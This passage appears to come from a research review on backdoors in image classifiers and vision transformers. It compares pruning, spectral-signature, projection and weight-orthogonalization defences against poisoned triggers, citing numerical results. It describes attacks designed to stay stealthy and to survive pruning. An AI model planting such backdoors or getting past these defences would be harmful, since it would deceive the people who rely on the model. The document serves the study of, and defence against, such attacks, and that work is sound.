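Older evidence from ordinary image classifiers is mixed on whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the held-out images that most strongly activated a given neuron with those that scored highest along a random direction. On handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a lower left loop. They saw the same pattern in AlexNet and concluded that individual neurons were no better than random directions for reading a layer's content.

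That comparison was made by eye, using only the pictures with the highest activations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead scored each layer by counting the different concepts its neurons detected. They used images in which people had outlined 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, wheels and textures. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and they called the neuron a detector for a concept if these regions overlapped the concept's outlines by more than 4% (the shared area divided by the combined area).

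Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a network trained to recognise places. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less with smaller rotations. The rotated layer contained the same information, since a following layer could reverse the rotation, so the loss must come from the choice of axes. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a full rotation also significantly reduced the score of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on a larger set of places and one on objects.

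The two findings are compatible because the images that most strongly activate a random direction can resemble one another even if the direction follows no single concept across the whole dataset. The count is the better evidence, although it covers only labelled concepts. It suggests that in convolutional layers with a ReLU, neurons are a sensible place to start looking for a trigger. Neither experiment included a poisoned network, and a concept's detector neuron may not contain all of the network's information about that concept.

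### A dense direction and a shared neuron

Having a dense direction and sharing neurons with clean features are separate properties of a trigger, though researchers often treat them as the same. A trigger might move 50 neurons that no clean feature uses, which makes its direction dense without any sharing. Or it might move only one neuron, which also responds to a clean feature such as dog snouts.

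Only the sharing of neurons is related to superposition, and features can share neurons without it. In the drawing of cats and dogs from the first section, the trigger and the animals used the same two neurons, but along directions at right angles. This is not superposition, because two features can fit in two dimensions without overlapping.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition as the cause. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on incidental polysemanticity, in which a network mixes features in the same neurons even though it has enough neurons to keep them apart.

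If a layer holds more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so removing one feature also damages others. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the largest cosine between two feature directions must be at least about 0.095, by a classical bound. In the most even arrangement, every pair has exactly that overlap. Projecting out the trigger direction then removes the whole trigger and about 0.9% of the squared length of every other feature. Deleting one neuron removes an average of 1% of the squared length of each feature, including the trigger. The two repairs therefore do almost the same damage to clean features, but the projection removes the trigger and the deletion leaves almost all of it.

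Real features are unlikely to be so evenly spaced. A trigger direction could lie close to one important clean direction and far from the rest, as with the overlap between backdoor and refusal directions in Kim and colleagues' language models. Removing the trigger direction would then damage the ability tied to that clean direction far more than the average.

Superposition also makes it risky to compare lists of neurons between networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that two networks can represent identical features and still look very different neuron by neuron. If each network mixes n features into m neurons at random, standard similarity scores between the two are only about m/n when m is much smaller than n. The same trigger could therefore affect different neurons in two networks that learned it equally well.

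### Adversarial examples and planted triggers

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make an already trained network give a wrong answer. Interference may explain how such small changes work. If the reading of one feature includes a little of many others, an attacker can change each of those slightly, and the effects add up. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition appeared.

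Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects a model's vulnerability to attack and whether robustness affects superposition. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the models more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could vary only robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately. They interpret this as less superposition, though it is an indirect measure. A strong attack on a network also raised the average number of active dictionary features in its last stage from 126 to 351.

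Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the compression directly. In a synthetic classification task, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example when the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes. In vision transformers trained on ten image classes, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict which other classes an attack would affect. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the network had to pass everything through two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability.

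Backdoors do not necessarily depend on superposition. An adversarial attack exploits overlaps between features that training happened to leave, while training on poisoned data makes the network respond to the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, even a linear classifier with no hidden features learns a backdoor if the trigger is strong enough. A network with a separate dimension for every feature might therefore resist adversarial perturbations and still have a backdoor, so there is no reason to expect reducing superposition to remove a backdoor.

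Interference could still affect a backdoor once it exists. If the trigger direction overlaps with many clean directions, small changes to those clean features might add up and activate the backdoor without the trigger. An attack through interference should also weakly activate many unrelated features, as in ResNet18, whereas a trigger with its own learned feature might add only a few strong ones. These are predictions from the theory. The comparison of active features that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* proposes would be one way to check the second prediction.

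## Finding the trigger in neurons: pruning defences

Pruning defences for image classifiers assume that a trigger ends up in a few neurons, although the theory of superposition does not settle whether it does. The defender has the network and usually a few hundred or a few thousand clean images, but not the trigger. They score every neuron, delete the most suspicious ones, and hope to remove the backdoor before losing too much accuracy. The defences differ mainly in how they score neurons, and each score is based on an assumption about what makes a backdoor neuron unusual.

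### How the defences choose neurons

**Fine-Pruning**, the defence from the first section, assumes that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues apply it to the last convolutional layer, deleting the least active neurons one at a time until clean accuracy drops by more than a set amount. Then they fine-tune the remaining network on clean data. Fine-tuning alone often fails because gradient descent only updates the weights of neurons that some training input activates, so dormant backdoor neurons don't change. In their speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 2%.

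Pruning alone, with a 4% limit on lost accuracy, had left the speech attack with a 13% success rate. Under the same limit, pruning cut the success rate from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector. The success rate fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, and many of the first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. These 2018 experiments show that the defender could separate the backdoor neurons from the useful ones. They don't show how many backdoor neurons there were, although they are often taken to mean that there were only a few.

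**Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP)**, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, selects neurons to prune by their sensitivity instead of their dormancy. According to *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024), the defender looks for the small changes to the neurons' weights that most increase the network's error on clean images, then prunes the neurons that are most sensitive to those changes. The assumption is that a backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's label, and that a small change to the right neurons' weights can activate it even without the trigger.

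**Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP)** needs no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Zheng and colleagues argue that a channel that detects a trigger has to turn a small change in the image into a large change in its output, so its constant should be high. They use an upper bound, which for channel k of layer l in a network with ReLUs is

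σ(Wₖ⁽ˡ⁾) · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽¹⁾),

where σ, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share every term except the first, so comparing them only requires σ(Wₖ⁽ˡ⁾). Zheng and colleagues compute it from the channel's weights, combined with those of the normalisation step that follows. They delete every channel for which

σ(Wₖ⁽ˡ⁾) > mean + u × standard deviation,

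with both statistics taken over the channels of that layer. They set u to 3 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and to 5 for Tiny ImageNet. The whole calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Under this rule, CLP can delete at most 1/(1 + u²) of a layer, whatever the distribution of the scores, because no larger share can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean. That is 10% when u is 3 and under 4% when u is 5. Even so, CLP reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet the success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%. This is better evidence of concentration than the Fine-Pruning results, because the evenly spread backdoor in the earlier worked example would still have worked on an average input after the loss of 10 of the 100 neurons. The comparison is rough,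 though, since CLP prunes every layer and the effects can add up.

A defender can also look for backdoor neurons using pre-activations, which are neurons' values before the non-linear function. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel and store a running mean and variance of its pre-activations from training. If the training data were poisoned, these statistics were computed partly from triggered images. The defender can compute the same statistics on clean images and prune the channels where the two sets differ most.

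Suppose a neuron's clean pre-activations have variance 1, the trigger raises them by t, and a share q of the training images contain the trigger. The stored mean is too high by qt, and the stored variance by q(1 − q)t². With t = 5 and 10% poisoning, the stored variance is 3.25 instead of 1, which is easy to notice. With 1% poisoning it is about 1.25, which might be mistaken for ordinary variation. The approach also assumes that the stored statistics are the ones recorded during training. An attacker who controls training could replace them by recomputing them on clean images before releasing the network.

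In **Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP)**, from 2023, the defender first trains the network to misclassify clean images, which should leave the backdoor largely intact. The defender then learns a mask, with one number per filter, that restores clean accuracy. Xu and Koffas (2025) explain in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that this recovery step pushes backdoor neurons towards inactivity because they do not help with the ordinary task. Finally, the defender prunes the filters with low mask values. The method works only if the network can recover clean accuracy without the backdoor's filters.

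### Trigger-activated change as a yardstick

All five scores are substitutes for a quantity that the defender cannot measure, which is how much the trigger changes each neuron. A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure it, using the trigger-activated change (TAC) mentioned earlier. For channel k, the formula of Zheng and colleagues is

TACₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ(δ(xᵢ))‖₂,

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's output on image x and δ(x) is the same image with the trigger. A convolutional channel outputs a whole map of values, one for each position in the image, and the norm reduces the difference between two maps to a single number. If each neuron has only one value per input, the norm is an absolute value, and the formula becomes

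TACⱼ = (|D₁ⱼ| + |D₂ⱼ| + … + |Dₙⱼ|) / n.

This is the average absolute entry in column j of D, the matrix of trigger differences. TAC is computed one column at a time, so it cannot show whether neurons change together. For example, with two neurons and two inputs, one trigger might change the activations by (1, 1) on both inputs, while another changes them by (1, 1) on the first input and (1, −1) on the second. Both triggers give each neuron a TAC of 1, but the stable rank is 1 for the first trigger and 2 for the second. TAC can therefore help count neurons, but it doesn't measure the number of directions.

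Computing TAC requires the trigger, so it can be used to evaluate defences but not as a defence itself. Zheng and colleagues used it to check their own score, a channel's Lipschitz bound, in a ResNet-18, a common convolutional classifier, with a BadNets patch as the trigger. In some layers a few channels had an extremely high TAC, and most of these also had an unusually high Lipschitz bound.

### Estimating TAC without the trigger

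In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tried to recover TAC at the last hidden layer from clean images alone. They argue that existing defences often prune the wrong neurons. When they compared each defence's top-ranked neurons with those that had the highest TAC, the overlap was often low. RNP did relatively well on CIFAR-10 and on a traffic-sign dataset, but poorly on Tiny ImageNet when the comparison included only its highest-ranked neurons.

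Their definition of TAC differs from the original only in keeping the sign of each change before averaging. A neuron that rises by 4 on half the inputs and falls by 4 on the other half has a TAC of 4 under the original definition and 0 under theirs. The list of signed averages is the mean trigger difference, the vector researchers usually use to estimate the trigger direction. So Iwahana and colleagues are estimating a direction, although they present their method as a way to find backdoor neurons.

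For each class k, they look for the shortest vector s that would make the network assign every clean image to that class when added to the image's activations:

minimise ½‖s‖²  subject to  (wₖ − wⱼ)·(aᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

Here aᵢ is the activation vector of clean image i, and wₖ contains the final layer's weights for class k. For each pair of classes, only the image that sets the strictest constraint matters, so with ten classes the problem has nine constraints. The solution is a linear combination of the nine differences wₖ − wⱼ. The estimate misses any part of the real trigger difference outside their span, but that part would not affect the final layer's choice of class.

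Iwahana and colleagues compare the lengths of these vectors to find the attacker's target. Poisoned training should bring the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, so that class's vector should be unusually short. In all six attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, the target's vector was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than average, while the next shortest was never more than 0.55 below average. In a clean network, the shortest vector was 1.48 standard deviations below average.

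The estimate closely resembled the true TAC, but using it for pruning did not work well. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 46.0% and lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 90.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, 16.8% of attacks still succeeded. The same vector was much more useful for fine-tuning. When Iwahana and colleagues trained the network to keep classifying clean images correctly after adding s to their activations, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.4%.

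The experiment doesn't establish that the backdoor was spread over too many neurons to prune. Iwahana and colleagues pruned a fixed fifth of the neurons, and a different fraction might have worked better. The pruning also affected only one layer, whereas fine-tuning can change every layer. In the BadNets network, however, pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 38%, and ordinary fine-tuning on clean data then brought it back to 100%. Enough of the backdoor therefore remained after pruning for the network to recover it.

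### The evidence for prominent neurons

Xu and Koffas provide the broadest evidence, having tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Four of the defences prune neurons, five fine-tune the network, and the rest try to detect a backdoored model, a triggered input or poisoned training data. Some of the attacks, such as WaNet, hide the trigger in the image, and others try to keep the network's activations on triggered images close to those on clean ones. If hiding a trigger in these ways also spread it across neurons, the TAC values should have been fairly even.

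Even attacks designed to be stealthy in the image or in the activations left prominent neurons that could be removed with little loss of accuracy. Xu and Koffas measured TAC for 512 channels near the end of a ResNet-18. In the backdoored networks, some channels had far higher values than any in a clean network. They then set every channel above a TAC threshold to zero and varied the threshold. For each of the ten attacks in this test, some threshold gave a low attack success rate while accuracy stayed high.

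This is good evidence that backdoors in ordinary convolutional networks tend to be concentrated in a few channels, but a plot with a few high values does not show how many channels are involved. If the other 500 channels each change a little, the participation ratio could still be large. Xu and Koffas also used the success rates to choose the thresholds, which a defender could not do.

Real defenders must rely on the substitute scores, which gave very different results on the same networks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded after each pruning defence, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. Narcissus is a clean-label attack. Adap-blend is a variant of Blended that gives some poisoned images their correct labels and uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

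| Attack | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 |
| WaNet | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Input-aware | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Narcissus | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
| Adap-blend | 95.5 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 1.6 |

Fine-Pruning left the Blended attack working perfectly, but ANP almost eliminated it while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network therefore contained a set of neurons that could be pruned to stop nearly all of the attacks, and Fine-Pruning did not remove it. The same reasoning applies to BadNets, where ANP succeeded but CLP left about half the attacks working.

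WaNet and the input-aware attack were the easiest to prune, which is surprising because input-aware triggers had looked like natural candidates for a spread-out backdoor. Xu and Koffas suggest that because these triggers change the image so little, the network needs especially strong internal features to respond to them. The WaNet result also weakens the contrast drawn at the start of this account. Nguyen and Tran could not remove WaNet by deleting the least active neurons, but CLP removed it both here and in the original tests by Zheng and colleagues, where the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.6%. The networks differed, but the earlier pruning probably failed because of which neurons it deleted, not how many.

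### The same attack in another training run

The same backdoor attack can use different neurons depending on how the network is trained. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) retrained networks with the sunglasses backdoor on which Fine-Pruning had first succeeded, varying ordinary settings such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimiser. Some of the resulting networks had backdoor neurons that were also active on clean faces, contrary to Fine-Pruning's assumption. In their main comparison, Fine-Pruning reduced the success rate of a sunglasses backdoor only from 99.98% to 96%, compared with 0% after pruning in the original experiment.

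Attackers can design backdoors to resist pruning, but backdoors can also survive it without being designed to. Veldanda and Garg tried Fine-Pruning on nine backdoored networks that weren't built to resist it, and it brought the attack success rate below 20% in only one. Another of the nine had three triggers, each with its own target label. Fine-Pruning eliminated the sunglasses trigger completely, but the lipstick trigger still worked 52% of the time and the coloured eyebrows 82%. Triggers in the same network can therefore differ in how hard they are to prune. Veldanda and Garg had searched for settings that made the attacks effective, so these results show that Fine-Pruning can fail, but not how often it does.

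Later defences also give inconsistent results. Zheng and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues both applied CLP with u = 3 to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a WaNet backdoor. In the experiment by Zheng's group, accuracy stayed at 94% and the attack almost never worked. In the one by Iwahana's group, accuracy fell to 10% and the attack's success rate was 100%, which is what a classifier would score if it gave every image the attacker's label. After Fine-Pruning, Blended's success rate was 3% for Zheng's group, 14% for Iwahana's group and nearly 100% for Xu and Koffas. Some of that variation comes from differences in the attack, since Xu and Koffas blended in random noise and Iwahana's group used a picture of Hello Kitty. We can't assume that any one of these numbers holds for Blended or WaNet in general.

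### Three reasons why pruning fails

**Wrong ranking.** The backdoor may depend on a few neurons that the defender could safely delete, but pruning by the score deletes other neurons first. Fine-Pruning's failure on Blended is a clear case, because ANP removed the backdoor from the same network. The sunglasses backdoor may be another case. Fine-Pruning reached its neurons late because they were active on clean faces, but a neuron can be active without being needed, so deleting them might have done little harm.

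**Neurons shared with clean features.** A defender may find the right neurons and still be unable to delete them because the ordinary task also depends on them. Li and colleagues looked for such neurons by deleting one filter at a time from ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor. For each deletion, they measured the rise in loss on clean images and on triggered images labelled with the attacker's target. Deleting some filters, which they call hybrid filters, raised both losses. They also found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the ordinary task. Even if a backdoor consisted of a single hybrid neuron, pruning it would damage the classifier. Sharing may partly explain the Adap-blend result for RNP, where the attack's success rate fell to 1.6% but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%. RNP might also have deleted too much.

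**Real dispersion.** The trigger may act through so many neurons that no small group is essential. This is the only one of the three explanations that concerns how many neurons the backdoor uses. Deleting one filter at a time is a poor test for it, because if a hundred neurons each contribute a hundredth of the effect, each deletion barely changes the backdoor's loss and all hundred neurons look irrelevant.

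Spreading a backdoor across many neurons does not always defeat pruning either. If the clean task does not use those hundred neurons, the defender can delete them all without losing accuracy. In each of its original tests, Fine-Pruning removed more than two thirds of a layer with little change in accuracy. The success or failure of pruning is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor's size, although success after only a few deletions is stronger evidence that the backdoor is small.

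A researcher who has the trigger can partly distinguish these explanations by deleting neurons in order of TAC and recording the attack's success rate and the clean accuracy after each deletion. If the attack stops after a few deletions and accuracy holds, any earlier failure came from the ranking. If a few deletions stop the attack but also ruin accuracy, the backdoor shares neurons with clean features. If the attack keeps working until a large part of the layer has been deleted, the backdoor is probably spread across many neurons.

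Dispersal over neurons is not the only possible explanation, because TAC measures how much a neuron changes but not how much the next layer uses that change. A neuron could have a high TAC and no influence on the output, so the researcher would waste early deletions on it. Even if the backdoor is dispersed over neurons, TAC cannot show whether those neurons move together along one direction or separately along many.

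## Finding the trigger as a direction in image models

A researcher has to study whole activation vectors, instead of scoring neurons one at a time, to see whether the neurons that a trigger affects change together. Two older methods used this geometric approach, although one of them, the feature-space hyperplane, is closer to pruning than its name suggests.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) study poisoned training sets. For example, an attacker might add pictures of planes with a trigger to the images labelled "bird", so that the class contains a large group of birds and a small group of mislabelled planes. The two groups overlap too much in the raw pixels to be told apart. But the trigger is a strong clue to the label, so the trained network amplifies it, and the two groups become more separated in the later layers.

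The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the activation vectors of all the images with one label. After subtracting their mean ā, the defender finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most, which is the top singular vector of the centred matrix. Each image then gets the score

(v·(aᵢ − ā))².

The defender deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrains from scratch. Centring does no harm here because only a minority of the images contain the trigger, though it can do harm when applied to a matrix of trigger differences.

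Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the two groups' means, and σ² a bound on the variance of each group in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the distance from the mean along v leaves less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. The reason is visible in the covariance of the mixed class:

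(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance only along Δ. When it is large enough, it pulls v towards Δ, and under the condition above the squared cosine between them is at least 2/3. This guarantee requires the means to be about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart when 1% is poisoned.

In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two largest singular values for clean bird images were 1,194 and 1,116. Adding plane images with the trigger raised the largest to 1,613 but the second only to 1,207, so most of the new variance lay along one direction. In one test, adding 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 in the bird class made the attack succeed 89.8% of the time. The method removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and retraining then lowered the success rate to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

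This is early evidence that a simple trigger shifts activations in a shared direction. However, v is not quite the trigger direction, because Δ separates triggered planes from clean birds and so also includes the difference between planes and birds.

The spectral signature defence depends on that separation between poisoned and clean images. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images lie close to the clean images of the target class. The defence was tested on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. It flagged 135, but for most pairs of classes these included none of the poisoned images. Researchers still build on the defence, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

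### The feature-space hyperplane

In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, proposed reconstructing an unknown trigger by searching for its effect on a late layer. They argue that a trigger works whatever else is in the picture, so the activations that represent it should be independent of the rest. They describe the triggered activations as lying on a hyperplane:

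H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}.

Here m is a mask that selects certain neurons, t lists the values those neurons take when the trigger is present, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

A hyperplane is usually the set of points where one weighted sum of the neurons has a fixed value, and every neuron can have a weight in the sum. H instead fixes the values of selected neurons one by one, so it is defined in the neuron basis. Wang and colleagues also limit the mask to 5% of the layer by default, so a dense direction would not fit this description.

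Their repair flips the sign of the selected neurons' activations. Across five combinations of dataset and attack, including WaNet and input-aware triggers, the average attack success rate fell from 96.8% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This agrees with Xu and Koffas's finding that a few channels in convolutional networks respond strongly to the trigger. The result is evidence that the backdoor is located in a few neurons, even though the paper describes it in geometric terms.

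### Estimating a direction and testing it

Recent studies estimate the trigger direction with a difference of means. Let aᵢ be a layer's activation vector for clean image i and aᵢ′ the vector for the same image with the trigger. Then

r = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ),  r̂ = r/‖r‖.

This is the average row of the matrix D from earlier, scaled to length one. Kim and colleagues' method for language models starts from the same difference.

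Any two groups of activation vectors have a mean difference, so finding one does not show that a backdoor is low-rank. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and a trigger shifts each input's activations by a length of 10 in its own random direction. With 100 inputs, the average shift still has a length of about 1. Dividing the average by its length gives a unit vector, but this vector captures only about 2% of the trigger's energy. Evidence that the backdoor is low-rank has to come from changing the network's activations along r̂ and checking whether the backdoor behavior changes.

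The simplest intervention is **steering**, which adds r to the activations of clean images or subtracts it from those of triggered ones. If adding r makes the network give the attacker's label, the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. If subtracting r restores the right label, the shared shift caused the error. Steering works poorly when the trigger's strength varies, because it shifts every input's activations by the same amount.

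**Projection** removes that variation too, because it deletes the whole component along r̂, however large it is. The version that Ahlers and colleagues tried, which keeps the component's clean average, is

a − (r̂·(a − μ))r̂,

where μ is the mean clean activation.

**Weight orthogonalization** builds the projection into the network. If a component multiplies its input by a matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream, the edited matrix is

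W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

For any input x, the new output is Wx − r̂(r̂·Wx), which is the old output with its component along r̂ removed. If we edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, no layer can put the trigger's signal back along r̂. Unedited bias terms add the same amount for every input, so they cannot carry information about the trigger.

A successful edit shows that the backdoor depends on the direction, which is more useful for repair than knowing whether the trigger's effect has a stable rank of 1. The edit does not establish that rank, because a backdoor might need two signals in different directions to fire, and removing either would stop it.

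### One direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues ran the broadest test of these interventions on images, using vision transformers. They downloaded backdoored models from the BackdoorBench collection, all with the same 12-block architecture. The models had been trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned.

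Besides BadNets, Blended, WaNet and input-aware triggers, the attacks included TrojanNN, SSBA and BPP. TrojanNN uses a patch, SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and BPP slightly reduces the precision of the colours. Not every attack was available for every dataset. Of the 48 networks, 33 had an attack success rate of at least 90%, and the averages below cover only those 33.

For each network, the team chose one direction from the layer where the effect of steering increased most from the previous layer. They then orthogonalized the initial embedding matrix and the output matrices of every attention and MLP block against that direction.

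| Dataset | Networks | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Nearly all of the remaining 6.7% success rate comes from the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. The success rate fell below 5% for every other attack, and it averaged 0.7% across the 20 networks trained on the other two datasets. With 5% poisoning, Blended on CIFAR-100 still worked 53.9% of the time after the edit, down from 99.5%.

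It isn't clear why. The Blended trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole image, so each region of the input contains a different part of it, and the signal might reach the classifier along several directions. But the same edit removed the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10, so the trigger's appearance cannot be the full explanation. These networks would be good candidates for measuring stable rank.

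Steering worked less well than orthogonalization. A vision transformer has one residual vector for each patch of the image and one for the class token, which collects information from the patches and determines the final answer. Adding the trigger direction to the class token alone made the network choose the attacker's label for 67.6% of clean images. Subtracting it restored the correct label for only 21.3% of triggered images. Steering all the tokens together raised these figures to 93.7% and 53.8%.

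One likely reason for the gap is that the team did not tune the steering strength, which often matters a lot. Another is that steering acts at only one layer. If the patches still contain the trigger's signal, attention can copy it back into the class token at the next layer, which orthogonalization prevents.

For the all-token result, Karayalçin and colleagues concatenated the vectors of all the tokens and averaged the differences, so the steering vector can differ at every position. It is a single direction only in the much larger space of all the tokens' activations combined. The orthogonalization result is stronger evidence for one direction in the residual stream because r̂ must have the same dimension as a single token's vector and is the same at every position.

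### Patch triggers and stealthy triggers

Repeating the steering at each layer shows where the direction starts to affect the model's output. All-token steering worked best in the earliest layers for BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended, whose triggers look the same on every image. Adding a fixed vector to all tokens in the early layers did not match the real trigger's success rate for WaNet, BPP and input-aware triggers.

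With a fixed trigger, success at an early layer is weak evidence about how later layers represent the backdoor. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a vector by a linear operation. Adding the average trigger difference just after that step is therefore nearly the same as pasting the trigger into the image, and it would work however the later layers represented the backdoor.

The class token better shows what the network itself computes. Steering it had almost no effect in the first few layers, but the effect then rose sharply over two or three layers. For SSBA, the rise began at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Stealthy triggers such as WaNet, SSBA and BPP generally reached the class token in earlier layers than fixed triggers.

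Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that this is because a stealthy trigger slightly disturbs the whole image, so the network can detect it in each patch separately. A patch in one corner needs a detector that depends on position, and its signal has to travel further. They found the same contrast when they trained two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet. With BadNets, class-token steering worked only in the last few layers of DeiT-S, while with WaNet it worked from around the middle. (Swin-S has no class token, so for that network they used the average over all tokens.)

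### Trigger or target class?

A direction that controls the backdoor might represent either the trigger or the attacker's target class. The two are hard to separate in late layers because the network has learned to assign triggered images to that class.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) moved the late-layer activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along the mean trigger difference in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered activations, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. They also found that the direction strongly raises the final layer's score for the target class and barely affects the other scores.

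That second finding weakens the first as evidence about the backdoor, because moving late activations towards a class should make a clean network choose that class too. The experiment therefore needs a clean network for comparison. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025), Amula, Samavedam and colleagues measured the shift caused by the trigger in the last block of a ResNet-18. It was well aligned with the line from the mean activation of an image's own class to that of the target class. They use this line as a stand-in for the trigger direction, since a defender who knows the target class can compute it from clean images.

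The same problem affects some of the orthogonalization results. In their appendix, Karayalçin and colleagues list a recall figure that appears to refer to the target class alone, meaning the share of its genuine images that the network still recognises. These are the numbers for CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, including two networks whose attacks were too weak for the averages above:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Target-class recall before | Target-class recall after |
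|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% | 0.0% | 91% | 70% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 53.9% | 92% | 81% |
| WaNet | 75.8% | 0.0% | 75% | 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 73% | 38% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% | 0.0% | 90% | 0% |

After the edit, the TrojanNN network no longer recognised the target class. Its overall accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6% because that class makes up just 1% of the test images. A classifier that never gives the attacker's label has an attack success rate of zero by definition, so this result does not show that the edit removed the trigger's signal specifically.

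The recovery of correct labels is also inconclusive. The edited TrojanNN network gave 55.7% of triggered images their original label, but a network might do the same if we only excluded the target class from its outputs, since the original label could often be the class with the second-highest score.

The edits for SSBA and BadNets look more specific, since they removed the attack while preserving most of the target class. The CIFAR-10 results are also reassuring, because losing one of the ten classes entirely would lower clean accuracy by nearly ten points, and the average drop was 1.5. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged across the study, but on datasets with many classes, this can hide serious damage to the target class.

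Adversarial examples provide some evidence that the direction can be specific to the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues searched for small changes to clean images that would cause any misclassification, without using the trigger. A CIFAR-100 network with 10% poisoning and a BPP trigger classified 1,327 of 3,200 altered images as the target class. From layer 6 onwards, the change in these images' class-token activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the trigger direction. The average was 0.23 or less for the other altered images.

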